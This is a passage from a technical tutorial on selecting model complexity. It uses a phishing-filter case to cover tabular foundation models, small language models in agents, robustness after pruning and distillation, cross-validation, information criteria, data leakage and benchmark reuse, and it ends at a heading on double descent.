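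Bottom-up is better for the phishing filter, because the company has plenty of labelled emails and a yes/no question, and can train A and B cheaply. Top-down is better when there are few labels, when the main doubt is whether the task can be done at all, or when the output is open-ended, as in drafting replies to customers, where no classical method is a serious candidate. If E is cheap enough to try once, the company could test A and E first. If both fail, it should check the labels and the requirement before trying the models in between.

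### Simple methods and pre-trained models on tables

Boosted trees were long the default choice for tabular data, and a bottom-up search could usually stop at them. Their main rivals are now tabular foundation models, neural networks pre-trained on a very large number of tables, most of them synthetic. A user gives the network a table of labelled examples and the new cases, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters.

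*Beyond IID* compared three of these models with eight others, including linear and logistic regression, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, on 142 datasets. The foundation models were significantly better on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best competitor on another 20%. They tended to do poorly when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or when its test cases came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops the TabPFN foundation models, and they declare this interest.

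The gap has since narrowed. According to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), the company's newest model ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still do best on grouped data, on large datasets, and on data where the test cases come later than the training cases. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, though, the new model matches its best rival on grouped and later-in-time data. These better predictions come from a much larger model, with 220 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the version 2 classifier.

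An independent comparison, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found no dominant winner. It ran boosted trees and neural networks with default settings on 3,030 datasets, and an earlier version of TabPFN on the 1,815 of them that were within TabPFN's size limits. It didn't include a linear model, and it excluded datasets that were too easy for its reference models. A simple model is most likely to be enough on those datasets, so the comparison probably makes complex models look more necessary than they are.

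*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared 33 methods for predicting loan defaults on 14 datasets. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repays. Guessing scores 0.5. TabPFN-3, a large pre-trained model, scored 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees, scored 0.750. In a separate test on samples of 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression, a simple model, 0.673. TabPFN-3's lead was small in both tests, and its lead over CatBoost shrank to 0.009 at 30,000 loans.

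The result is different for a lender that needs to know how many loans will default in total. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, and CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points on average. Logistic regression, the simplest of these models and the worst at ranking borrowers in small samples, predicted the overall default rate best and was off by only 0.08 points. A lender can correct such a bias with a separate calibration step, so it doesn't rule out TabPFN-3, but the lender still has to specify in the requirement which kind of error matters.

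Language models can also process tables if each row is written out as text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that this approach has its clearest advantage when labelled data are extremely scarce, because the model can use what it learned in pre-training. The phishing company has 20,000 labels, so it needs that knowledge less. But emails are already text, and word counts discard word order, so D and E may still have an advantage that they wouldn't have on loan records.

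### Small language models in agents

People argue most about whether a small language model can replace a large one in agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025, that meant most models below 10 billion parameters. The paper argues that an agent mostly uses its language model for a few narrow, repetitive tasks, such as turning a request into a command in a fixed format, and that a small model fine-tuned for such a task is good enough. It estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

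"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the language-model calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company. It estimates 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are weak evidence because they are judgements based on what each system uses its model for, and nobody replaced the calls and measured the results.

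Belcak and colleagues also discuss the objection that larger models of the same generation understand language better in general. They reply that fine-tuning and splitting a problem into simple steps make this less important. A more practical objection is that a large shared model can be cheaper per request, because a company that runs its own small model has to keep it busy and pay people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a valid view and say the answer depends on the case.

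Their method for switching is a version of top-down search. The team runs the agent with a large model and records its calls, removes sensitive data, groups the calls into recurring tasks, and fine-tunes a small model for each task. As a rule of thumb, they suggest fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, so the phishing company's 20,000 emails would be enough. If the team left the sensitive data in, the small model could reveal one customer's information to another.

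Wang and Brorsson provide measurements, but for a different question. They tested 27 small open models on 20 financial datasets, with 50 examples from each. They ran each model alone, as a single agent with a calculator and web search, and as a team of three specialised agents under a supervisor.

| Set-up | Valid answers | Quality gain over the model alone | Seconds per example | Tokens per example |
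|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99.67% | 0 | 12.4 | 2,356 |
| Single agent | 79.92% | 4.85 | 23.3 | 8,040 |
| Team of agents | 72.01% | 0.36 | 22.8 | 14,618 |

The single agent clearly had the largest quality gain, although the gain is an index that combines each dataset's own measure, so its units have no direct meaning. The agent failed to return a valid answer about one time in five, often because its working notes became too long for the model. Energy per token fell from 1.83 millijoules for the model alone to 1.02 for the single agent, but energy per example roughly doubled, from about 4.3 to 8.2 joules, because the agent used so many more tokens.

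The study's main results don't include a large model for comparison, so they can't show whether small models are good enough to replace large ones. They do show that a system can become more complex and less reliable even when the model has no more parameters. The models working alone also remained competitive at classifying text, which is what a phishing filter does. If the company wrapped D in an agent that failed on 20% of emails, it could not meet a 3% error ceiling without a fallback. Wang and Brorsson recommend this kind of backup, which could be running D alone on the emails where the agent failed.

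### Ways to vary complexity

Each of the five candidates is a family of models, so the company can make any of them simpler or more complex. The most direct way is to change the features, the pieces of information the model receives. The NCSC cites a rule of thumb for regression of ten training cases per predictor. Under that rule, A could use about 2,000 words instead of 10,000. Architecture determines what kinds of relation a model can express. For example, a tree with three levels of questions can combine up to three words, while logistic regression can't combine any.

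Size is the number of trees, layers or units within an architecture, and you can often cut it a lot. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested a half-depth version of TabPFNv2 on eight medical datasets, and it scored within 0.01 of the full model on all of them. On two sets of hospital records, boosted trees beat both versions by at least 0.04, so on those datasets changing the architecture improved scores more than doubling the depth did.

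Regularisation, such as weight decay, keeps the size the same but restrains the parameters. Suppose that a model has a single parameter *w*, and that its loss on the training data is (*w* − 2)², so that training without a penalty gives *w* = 2. With a squared penalty, training minimises

(*w* − 2)² + *λw*²

and the result is *w* = 2/(1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. A strength of 1 halves the parameter, and no strength makes it exactly zero. With the penalty *λ*|*w*| instead, the result is *w* = 2 − *λ*/2 until *λ* reaches 4, and zero from then on. So a squared penalty shrinks all the weights, while an absolute-value penalty also removes some words from the model altogether, which makes it easier to read.

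Early stopping has a similar effect. Developers end training when the error on validation data stops improving, before the parameters fully fit the training data. This limits how far the parameters adjust without reducing their number. In the same example, suppose training starts at *w* = 0 and each step covers 20% of the remaining distance to 2. After three steps, *w* is 0.98, almost the same as with a squared penalty of strength 1.

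Pruning and distillation produce a smaller model from one that already works. They are attractive in a top-down search because the company could train E, find that it passes, and then shrink it. But the smaller model may not be as robust, even if its clean accuracy is the same.

### Robustness after pruning

Pruning typically removes the parameters closest to zero, and often includes further training to recover lost accuracy. It can remove individual parameters (unstructured pruning) or whole units or filters (structured pruning). Structured pruning saves more computation on ordinary hardware.

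*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about structured compression. A network is easy to compress in this way if a few units or directions account for most of the weight in each layer. A layer stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the squares of these factors add up to the sum of the layer's squared weights. If that sum is 4 and four directions share it equally, each factor is 1. If a single direction has all of it, the factor is 2, so an attacker who aims a small change along that direction gets twice the effect.

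Experiments on several datasets and architectures confirmed the pattern, which persisted under adversarial training. The vulnerability comes from the concentration of weight, regardless of what caused it. Removing the weak directions from a trained layer doesn't change the strongest factor, so the danger is greatest when developers deliberately train a network to be easy to compress. Barsbey and colleagues also cite earlier work by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity (many parameters at zero) improved robustness but excessive sparsity reduced it.

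*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It proves that pruning can only improve certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee about how much harm a limited attack can do. However, certified robustness does not measure how well the model does its task. A network with all its parameters at zero gives the same output for every input, so no attack can change its behaviour, but it is useless. In one simulated task, robustness rose until pruning had removed about 40% of the network, and beyond that the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the gain.

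In a small experiment, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and tested it against attacks and hardware faults that set parameters to zero. Adversarial training made the network more resistant to attacks but more sensitive to the faults, and the amount of pruning had little systematic influence on this trade-off. The results varied a lot between runs, and a three-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

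These studies used different kinds of pruning, tasks and definitions of robustness, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Light pruning is often harmless and sometimes helpful, but a developer can't assume that any level is safe. If the company prunes D, it should treat the result as a sixth candidate and repeat the attack tests on it.

### Robustness after distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the true labels. If E rates one phishing email at 99% and another at 60%, the student learns that the second one is a borderline case, which the label "phishing" doesn't reveal. A common loss is

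(1 − *λ*) × mismatch with the true label + *λ* × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

where *λ* is between 0 and 1.

A student model can perform almost as well as its teacher on familiar data and still be more brittle. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, observed that the gap between the two is much larger under distribution shift. One cause is that the student learns accidental patterns in the data used for distillation. Another is that standard distillation trains the student to copy the teacher equally on every example, including those where the teacher relies on such patterns.

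Their remedy is to paraphrase each training example several times and check how much the teacher's predictions vary. If *D* is the average disagreement between versions, the example gets a weight proportional to exp(−*D*/*τ*), where *τ* sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. An email that E rates the same in every wording counts fully, and one with a disagreement of *τ* counts about 37% as much. Compared with standard distillation, this raised average accuracy on shifted data by 4.34 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and raised the average score by 14.94 points for answering questions about a text. The larger gain suggests that standard distillation can lose a lot of robustness that the student could have kept.

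*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) recounts that distillation at first seemed to make models less sensitive to adversarial examples, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that it didn't stop. Later research concluded that robustness comes from adversarial training, and that distillation can pass it from teacher to student. Distilling an ordinary E would therefore not protect the phishing filter from an attacker who changes words.

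A robust teacher doesn't guarantee a robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) tested a diverse set of teachers and found that some of the most robust ones produced students with poor robustness. A common explanation is that the student is too small to imitate such a teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer a different explanation and prove it for a two-layer network. Some training examples are too hard for the student to learn robustly. If the teacher is confident about them, the student can match it only by memorising noise, which eventually outweighs the useful pattern. If the teacher is uncertain about them, training doesn't push the student to memorise them.

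This suggests choosing a teacher whose predictions are uncertain on the examples its student can't learn. Lee and Chung found that this uncertainty predicted the student's robustness well. The teacher's own robustness score predicts it much less reliably, so if the company distils E into a model the size of C, it has to attack the student itself to find out whether the student meets the 20% limit.

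## Finding excess complexity with held-out data

The phishing company can now train its five candidates and test them on emails that weren't used to train them. It divides the 20,000 labelled emails into ten parts and trains each candidate ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The training error is the average over the ten runs, and the validation error is the average over the ten left-out parts.

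| Candidate | Training error | Validation error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: logistic regression | 4.6% | 4.9% | 0.3 points |
| B: boosted trees | 1.6% | 2.7% | 1.1 points |
| C: neural network | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.5 points |
| D: language model, 400 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.1 points |
| E: language model, 12 billion parameters | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3 points |

### Training error and validation error

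Model A underfits, since it misclassifies 4.6% of even its training emails. It also has the smallest gap between training and held-out error, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is good.

D has a wide gap, and its near-perfect training score suggests that it memorised some emails. Yet it also has the lowest validation error, with about 440 errors on the 20,000 emails when they are new to it, compared with 480 for C and 540 for B. Any memorisation did not make D worse than the simpler candidates on new emails, so the gap alone doesn't prove that its complexity is harmful. The gap shows only that D's training error can't be used to predict its error on new emails.

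E is 30 times the size of D and makes 20 more errors. The extra size brought no benefit here, though a difference of 20 errors is too small to show that E is worse.

This comparison doesn't show where the remaining errors come from. If someone mislabelled 1% of the emails at random, even a perfect filter would appear to get 1% wrong, and no change in complexity would help. The comparison also doesn't show whether a smaller version of the same model would do as well.

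### Validation curves and learning curves

A validation curve answers that last question. The company changes one setting that controls a model's complexity and plots both errors. Suppose it varies the number of trees in B:

| Trees | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Up to 300 trees, the training and validation errors both fall, so the added trees capture real structure. Between 300 and 1,000, only the training error falls, so the extra 700 trees make the model larger without making it more accurate. At 3,000, the validation error rises because the model is overfitting harmfully. Comparing errors across model sizes is the most direct test for excess complexity, because it compares a model with simpler versions of itself.

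The curve shows the effect of only one setting at a time, and trees with more leaves might reach the turning point sooner. It also covers only the sizes the company tried. Because of double descent, a team that stops when a large neural network's error first rises may stop too early.

A learning curve keeps the model the same and varies the amount of training data. Suppose the company gets these results, with the training error first and the validation error second:

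| Training emails | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 3.9% / 5.3% | 0.0% / 3.6% |
| 9,000 | 4.4% / 5.0% | 0.0% / 2.7% |
| 18,000 | 4.6% / 4.9% | 0.1% / 2.2% |

A's training and validation errors have almost met, well above the 3% ceiling, so more emails would hardly help and A needs more complexity. D's validation error is still falling, so part of the gap between its two errors comes from a shortage of data. With only 4,500 emails, D would have failed. The National Cyber Security Centre suggests using learning curves to judge whether a dataset is large enough for classification. But any estimate beyond the last row is a guess, and it assumes that new emails will resemble the old ones.

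### Cross-validation

The company's procedure is *k*-fold cross-validation with *k* = 10, and each left-out part is a fold. The estimate is

validation error = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*y*₁, *ŷ*₁) + … + *L*(*yₙ*, *ŷₙ*)]

where *yᵢ* is the label of email *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction from the run that left out that email's fold, and *L* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Every email counts exactly once, so the estimate uses all the data, which matters most when data are scarce.

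Each run trains on 18,000 emails, so the estimate slightly understates how well a model trained on all 20,000 will perform. *Cross validation for model selection* (Yates, Aandahl and colleagues, 2022), a guide for ecologists, recommends leaving out one example at a time to keep this bias small. For E, that would mean fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model 20,000 times. When leaving out one example at a time takes too much computation, the guide recommends either approximating it or using *k*-fold cross-validation with a correction for the bias if *k* is below 10.

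Cross-validation gives too optimistic a score if the company uses the same folds to tune a model and to judge it. Nested cross-validation avoids this. For each of the ten outer folds, the company chooses a setting by running a second cross-validation on the other nine, trains a model with that setting on all nine, and scores it on the outer fold. With ten settings to compare and ten inner folds, this takes 10 × (10 × 10 + 1) = 1,010 training runs, which is easy for B but not for E. Yates and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation whenever tuning comes before the choice between models. It scores the whole tuning procedure. Different outer folds may lead to different settings, so the company still has to choose the final one.

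### How certain the scores are

D's error varies between 1.0% and 3.8% over the ten folds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Pure chance would give only about 0.33 for folds of 2,000 independent emails. The folds differ more than that because the company keeps all emails from the same phishing campaign in one fold, and some campaigns are harder to detect. The usual formula for the standard error of the average divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds:

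0.9/√10 = 0.28

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which for D is from about 1.6% to 2.8%.

The formula assumes that the folds are independent, but they are not. Any two runs share 16,000 of their 18,000 training emails, so a batch of mislabelled emails that misleads one run probably misleads most of the others. If each error has variance *a* and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average over *n* emails is

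(*a*/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 20,000 emails, a correlation of 0.0001 triples the variance. The spread between folds reflects correlation within each fold but not correlation between folds.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) shows how much this can matter in a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which were relevant. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To achieve the intended 10%, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide. If D's interval needed the same correction, it would extend from 1.3% to 3.1%, so even D, the most accurate candidate, might not meet the 3% ceiling.

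Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on many different datasets than of the error of the one model trained on the data at hand. D's 2.2% therefore estimates the average error of models trained the way D was. The copy the company installs may have a somewhat lower or higher error, which only fresh test data can measure.

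*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) checked the usual intervals on up to 1,850 real datasets with yes/no labels. Nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value only 55% of the time. Roth's best alternative, which uses the standard deviation between folds without dividing it by √*k*, contained it about 87% of the time. For D, this method would give an interval from 0.4% to 4.0%, which is too wide to be much use.

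The 55% figure probably overstates the problem, because Roth's reference value was itself an estimate from a held-out half of each dataset. If both halves are equally noisy, even a perfectly calibrated interval would contain that estimate only about 83% of the time. The gap between 55% and 83% is still large, and it agrees with the simulation by Bates and colleagues, so teams have reason to doubt a narrow cross-validation interval.

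### The one-standard-error rule

Leo Breiman and colleagues proposed the one-standard-error rule for choosing the size of a decision tree. The rule is to pick the simplest model whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. D has the lowest error, 2.2%, and the standard error is 0.28 percentage points, so the cut-off is 2.48%. B's error of 2.7% is above the cut-off and C's 2.4% is below it, so C is the model to use under this rule.

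B also meets the 3% ceiling and is simpler than C. The ceiling should take priority, because the company derived it from the task, while the cut-off depends on which other models are on the list. The rule is most useful when nobody can say how much error is acceptable.

The choice of C also depends on D's estimated standard error, which may be inaccurate. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) reports simulations in which such estimates were 50 to 100% too high or too low in various situations. If D's true standard error were 0.14, the cut-off would be 2.34% and the rule would pick D. If it were 0.56, the cut-off would be 2.76% and the rule would pick B.

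In those simulations, the rule was usually better at identifying which inputs mattered than choosing the model with the lowest validation error, but often worse at prediction. On real data, the loss in prediction accuracy was small. For Boston house prices, the model with the lowest validation error predicted better in 52 to 57% of repetitions and used an average of 11 inputs, compared with 8 for the rule's model. The rule can also shrink the model much more. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it halved the size of the selected model, which had the same effect as choosing the model using only about 23% of the training data.

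One standard error is only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that a conventional significance test would use a threshold of about 1.6 standard errors. Using the rule also requires a reason to prefer the simpler model. *Identifying and Fitting Eclipse Maps of Exoplanets with Cross-Validation* (2024) uses standard errors to choose between simpler and more complex maps of a planet, but not to set the regularisation strength, because the researchers had no prior reason to prefer more or less regularisation.

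### Comparing two models fold by fold

The rule treats D's standard error as the uncertainty in the comparison between C and D. But both models face the same hard folds, so much of that uncertainty affects them equally. The company can remove it by subtracting one model's error from the other's in each fold:

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
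| C (%) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| D (%) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| C − D | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The differences average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the standard error of their mean is 0.31/√10 = 0.10. If the company had treated the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.41. With pairing, C is two standard errors worse than D, so a one-standard-error rule based on the differences would pick D.

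Yates and colleagues recommend a modified rule of this kind. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) compares the original and modified rules on a nuclear physics task, deciding how many resonances (peaks in how strongly a nucleus reacts) the data contained. The original rule, which ignores the correlation between the models' scores, found far too few resonances. The modified rule came very close to the true number.

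Pairing doesn't make the folds independent. If the standard error of the difference also needed to be 1.6 times as large, C would be only about 1.25 standard errors worse than D. We would still choose D with a threshold of 1 standard error, but we would choose C with a threshold of 1.6.

Theory gives some support to paired comparisons. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, cross-validation can reliably pick the better of two methods even though it is a poor guide to the error of either fitted model. But Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, found an exception with the lasso, which is linear regression with an absolute-value penalty. When they compared two lasso fits with slightly different penalties, the intervals for each fit's error were accurate, but the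 intervals for the difference were much too narrow.

The cause is that the true difference between two similar fits shrinks as data accumulate, and the instability of the comparison shrinks more slowly. Bayle and colleagues measure this by the ratio

*r* = *nγ*/*σ*²

where *n* is the number of training examples, *γ* measures how much the result changes when one of them changes, and *σ*² is the variance of the expected loss difference from one test example to another. The intervals are reliable if *r* goes to zero as *n* grows. For two lasso fits, it grows at least as fast as √*n* whenever some inputs are irrelevant, so more data don't solve the problem. In simulations with the squared penalty, comparisons were stable.

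Nobody has shown that this problem affects comparisons between a neural network and a language model. It is a greater concern when a team compares two nearly identical settings of one model. Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative that combines separate intervals for the two models, but the result is often very wide.

A team doesn't have to choose a single model at this stage. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes how to calculate a set of models that probably includes the best one. The phishing company can apply this idea more simply by dropping A and running the attack tests on all four candidates that meet the ceiling. The 0.2-point difference between C and D is 40 emails in 20,000, which doesn't affect whether either model meets the company's requirement.

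### AIC and BIC

Information criteria estimate how well a model will do on new data without holding any data out. They start from the fit to the training data and add a penalty for each parameter. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2*p* − 2 ln *L̂*

BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L̂*

Here *p* is the number of fitted parameters, *n* is the number of examples, and *L̂* is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the training data. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. With 20,000 emails, ln *n* is 9.9, so BIC penalises each parameter about five times as heavily as AIC. If the company adds 1,000 words to a version of A, ln *L̂* has to rise by more than 1,000 to improve AIC and by more than about 4,950 to improve BIC.

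AIC is better for prediction. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) summarises results showing that AIC-type methods achieve the best possible worst-case rate of error for squared loss, whether or not a fixed number of parameters can describe the true relation. BIC is better for identifying the true model if that model is among the candidates and there are enough data. As Yates and colleagues note, leaving out one example at a time gives the same result as AIC in very large samples, so AIC can be used instead and takes less computation.

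Both criteria require a model fitted by maximum likelihood, a parameter count that reflects how much freedom the model uses, and many more examples than parameters. Logistic regression on 1,000 words without a penalty meets these conditions. With all 10,000 words and 20,000 emails, even A may not meet them, because there are only two emails per word. B, C, D and E don't meet them, because their parameter counts are a poor measure of how much freedom they use.

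AIC fails in a more basic way when a model fits the training data exactly. For regression with normally distributed noise, −2 ln *L̂* equals *n* times the logarithm of the mean squared training error, plus a constant that is the same for all models. If we omit that constant and count the noise variance as a parameter, the AIC for the four measurements from the first section is 4.7 for the constant model and −6.8 for the line, so choosing the lower AIC correctly selects the line. But the cubic's training error is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the cubic would have the lowest AIC however large the penalty on parameters.

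### Different random seeds

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. If the company retrains D on the same emails with several seeds and the validation error ranges from 2.0% to 2.5%, it can't conclude from a single run that D is 0.2 points better than C.

The company should also count how often the copies disagree. Two copies that each get 440 emails wrong might fail on the same 440, or they might disagree on as many as 880. Frequent disagreement means that the data don't fully determine D's behaviour, which is a sign that D has more freedom than it needs. The average error doesn't reveal this. But agreement between the copies doesn't show that they are right, since they may all have learned the same accidental pattern.

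Reporting only the best seed exaggerates accuracy. In Roth's experiments, logistic regression gave the same result with every seed. For random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. In another of Roth's experiments, the increase for the best of 10 was 0.045, so the exact size is uncertain. The effect was close to zero on datasets with at least 5,000 rows.

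### Shuffled labels

To see how much a model can memorise, the company can shuffle the labels so that they have nothing to do with the emails. Any training accuracy beyond chance is then memorisation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports the best-known test of this kind, in which standard image networks fitted completely random labels perfectly with unchanged training settings. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the networks got 90% wrong, the same as guessing.

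Such a result measures capacity and gives little evidence about harm. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) notes that larger networks often generalise better on real tasks, although they can fit almost any set of random labels. It also describes cases where first training a network on random labels helped it learn new images with real labels. If D can memorise 18,000 shuffled labels, the company learns only that a low training error is not evidence of quality.

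The test is more useful for finding mistakes in the validation procedure. With shuffled labels and two equally common classes, the validation error should be close to 50%. If it is 40%, information about the validation labels must have reached the model. This might happen if someone used all 20,000 labels to choose the most predictive words before splitting the data into folds. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) recommends checking whether the whole selection procedure is statistically significant before choosing a model. It warns that even then the best candidate may not be fit for its purpose.

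### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the held-out data gets into training or selection. Roth measured the effects of different kinds of leakage by running a correct and a flawed procedure on the same 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs with averages calculated from all the data, which textbooks often warn against, barely changed the AUC. Choosing the best of ten configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040. Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, so part of the gain came from picking a better configuration. Roth estimated that luck accounted for about 90% of the gain on datasets of around 2,000 rows, but less than 10% on datasets of 100,000.

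Duplicates between the training and evaluation data matter most for choosing complexity, because they can make a complex model look better than a simple one when it has only memorised more. Roth copied some evaluation rows into the training data and tested six methods. The more easily a method could memorise single examples, the more its score rose. Duplicates inflated the score of an unrestricted decision tree by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression when they made up 5% of the rows, and by 0.064 more at 30%.

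Near-copies are especially common among phishing emails, since a campaign may send the same text to hundreds of people with only the names changed. If copies were in both the training and validation parts, D could recognise them without learning anything general. The company avoids this by keeping each campaign in one fold. But if some of the emails were posted online, D and E may have been pre-trained on them, and changing the folds can't correct that.

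Random folds also mix old and new examples, so a model can be trained on data that is newer than the data it is tested on. Roth compared random folds with tests on later data for 14 datasets with genuine dates, using the same amount of training data for both. Random folds raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, though the effect varied a lot between datasets. The company should therefore use cross-validation only to narrow down the candidates, and then test its choice on emails that arrive afterwards.

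### Many candidates and reused benchmarks

The more models a team compares on the same validation data, the more the winning model's validation error is likely to understate its true error. Suppose 20 models all have a true error of 2.5%, and each validation score has an independent standard error of 0.28 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 2.0% on average. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

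A large search doesn't always cause serious overfitting. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compares automated methods that each tried up to 200 configurations. Validation results were consistently somewhat better than test results, but the gap was similar for nearly all methods and wouldn't have changed the main conclusions. This is good evidence that an ordinary search can be safe, but checking whether a particular search was safe still requires a separate test set.

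Public benchmarks are an extreme case, because thousands of researchers may use the same test set to choose their models for years. To measure the effect, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image datasets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Roth treats the ImageNet drop as evidence that repeated use had inflated the old scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) instead attributes most of the drops to differences between the old and new images.

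The second explanation fits the results better. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the quirks of the old images, the newer models' lead should have largely disappeared on the new images. So the benchmark rankings were fairly trustworthy, but the accuracy figures did not reliably predict accuracy on new images, even when people had tried to collect them in the same way.

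That reassurance may not extend to newer benchmarks that report many scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies how large a test set must be to stay accurate when people keep adapting their submissions. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there is a small fixed number of criteria, but with the square root when there are only moderately more. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100. Simple attacks on four language-model benchmarks also gave the researchers a practical reason to doubt that reuse is usually safe.

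Automated search reuses a test set more heavily than people do. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score better on a benchmark. Even with 10,000 evaluation examples, one selection method accepted 71 changes that were not real improvements. But being very strict also limited progress. With 2,000 examples, a cautious method accepted only 1.3 changes per run and improved true performance by 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for a method designed to control for reuse of the examples. If the phishing company lets an agent tune its filter, it should keep the final test emails out of the agent's reach.

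### Data from the same source

Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so even a perfect validation procedure can't measure how well a model does on examples unlike them. The line and the cubic from the first section were hard to tell apart within the range of their data, but their predictions differed widely at *x* = 5.

The phishing emails could hide a similar difference. If nearly all the legitimate emails contain the company's standard footer, D could reach its 2.2% error partly by treating a missing footer as a sign of phishing. This would lower D's cross-validation error in every fold, because the legitimate emails in every fold have the footer. If the company redesigned the footer, D might start blocking emails from colleagues. B might rely on the footer more or less than D does, and the validation table doesn't show which.

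Testing on later emails would reveal the problem only if the redesign happened during the test period. It also can't measure how D would do at another company, or against an attacker who keeps changing words until an email gets through. The company can reject A because it already fails on familiar emails, but the half-point difference between B and D doesn't show which would lose more accuracy when the emails change.

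## Why a larger model sometimes generalises better

The validation curve for the boosted trees made excess complexity easy to recognise, because the error stopped falling and then rose. Large neural networks can behave differently. Suppose the phishing company trains wider and wider versions of its neural network C, each for as long as it takes to fit the emails as closely as it can. The errors may then go through four stages:

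1. The smallest networks underfit. As they grow, they capture more real structure, and both training and validation error fall.
2. The networks start to fit noise. Training error keeps falling, but validation error rises.
3. Validation error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training example.
4. Beyond the threshold, training error stays at zero and validation error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

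This pattern, double descent, is the main challenge to the idea that complexity beyond some point does harm.

### Why the error peaks at the threshold

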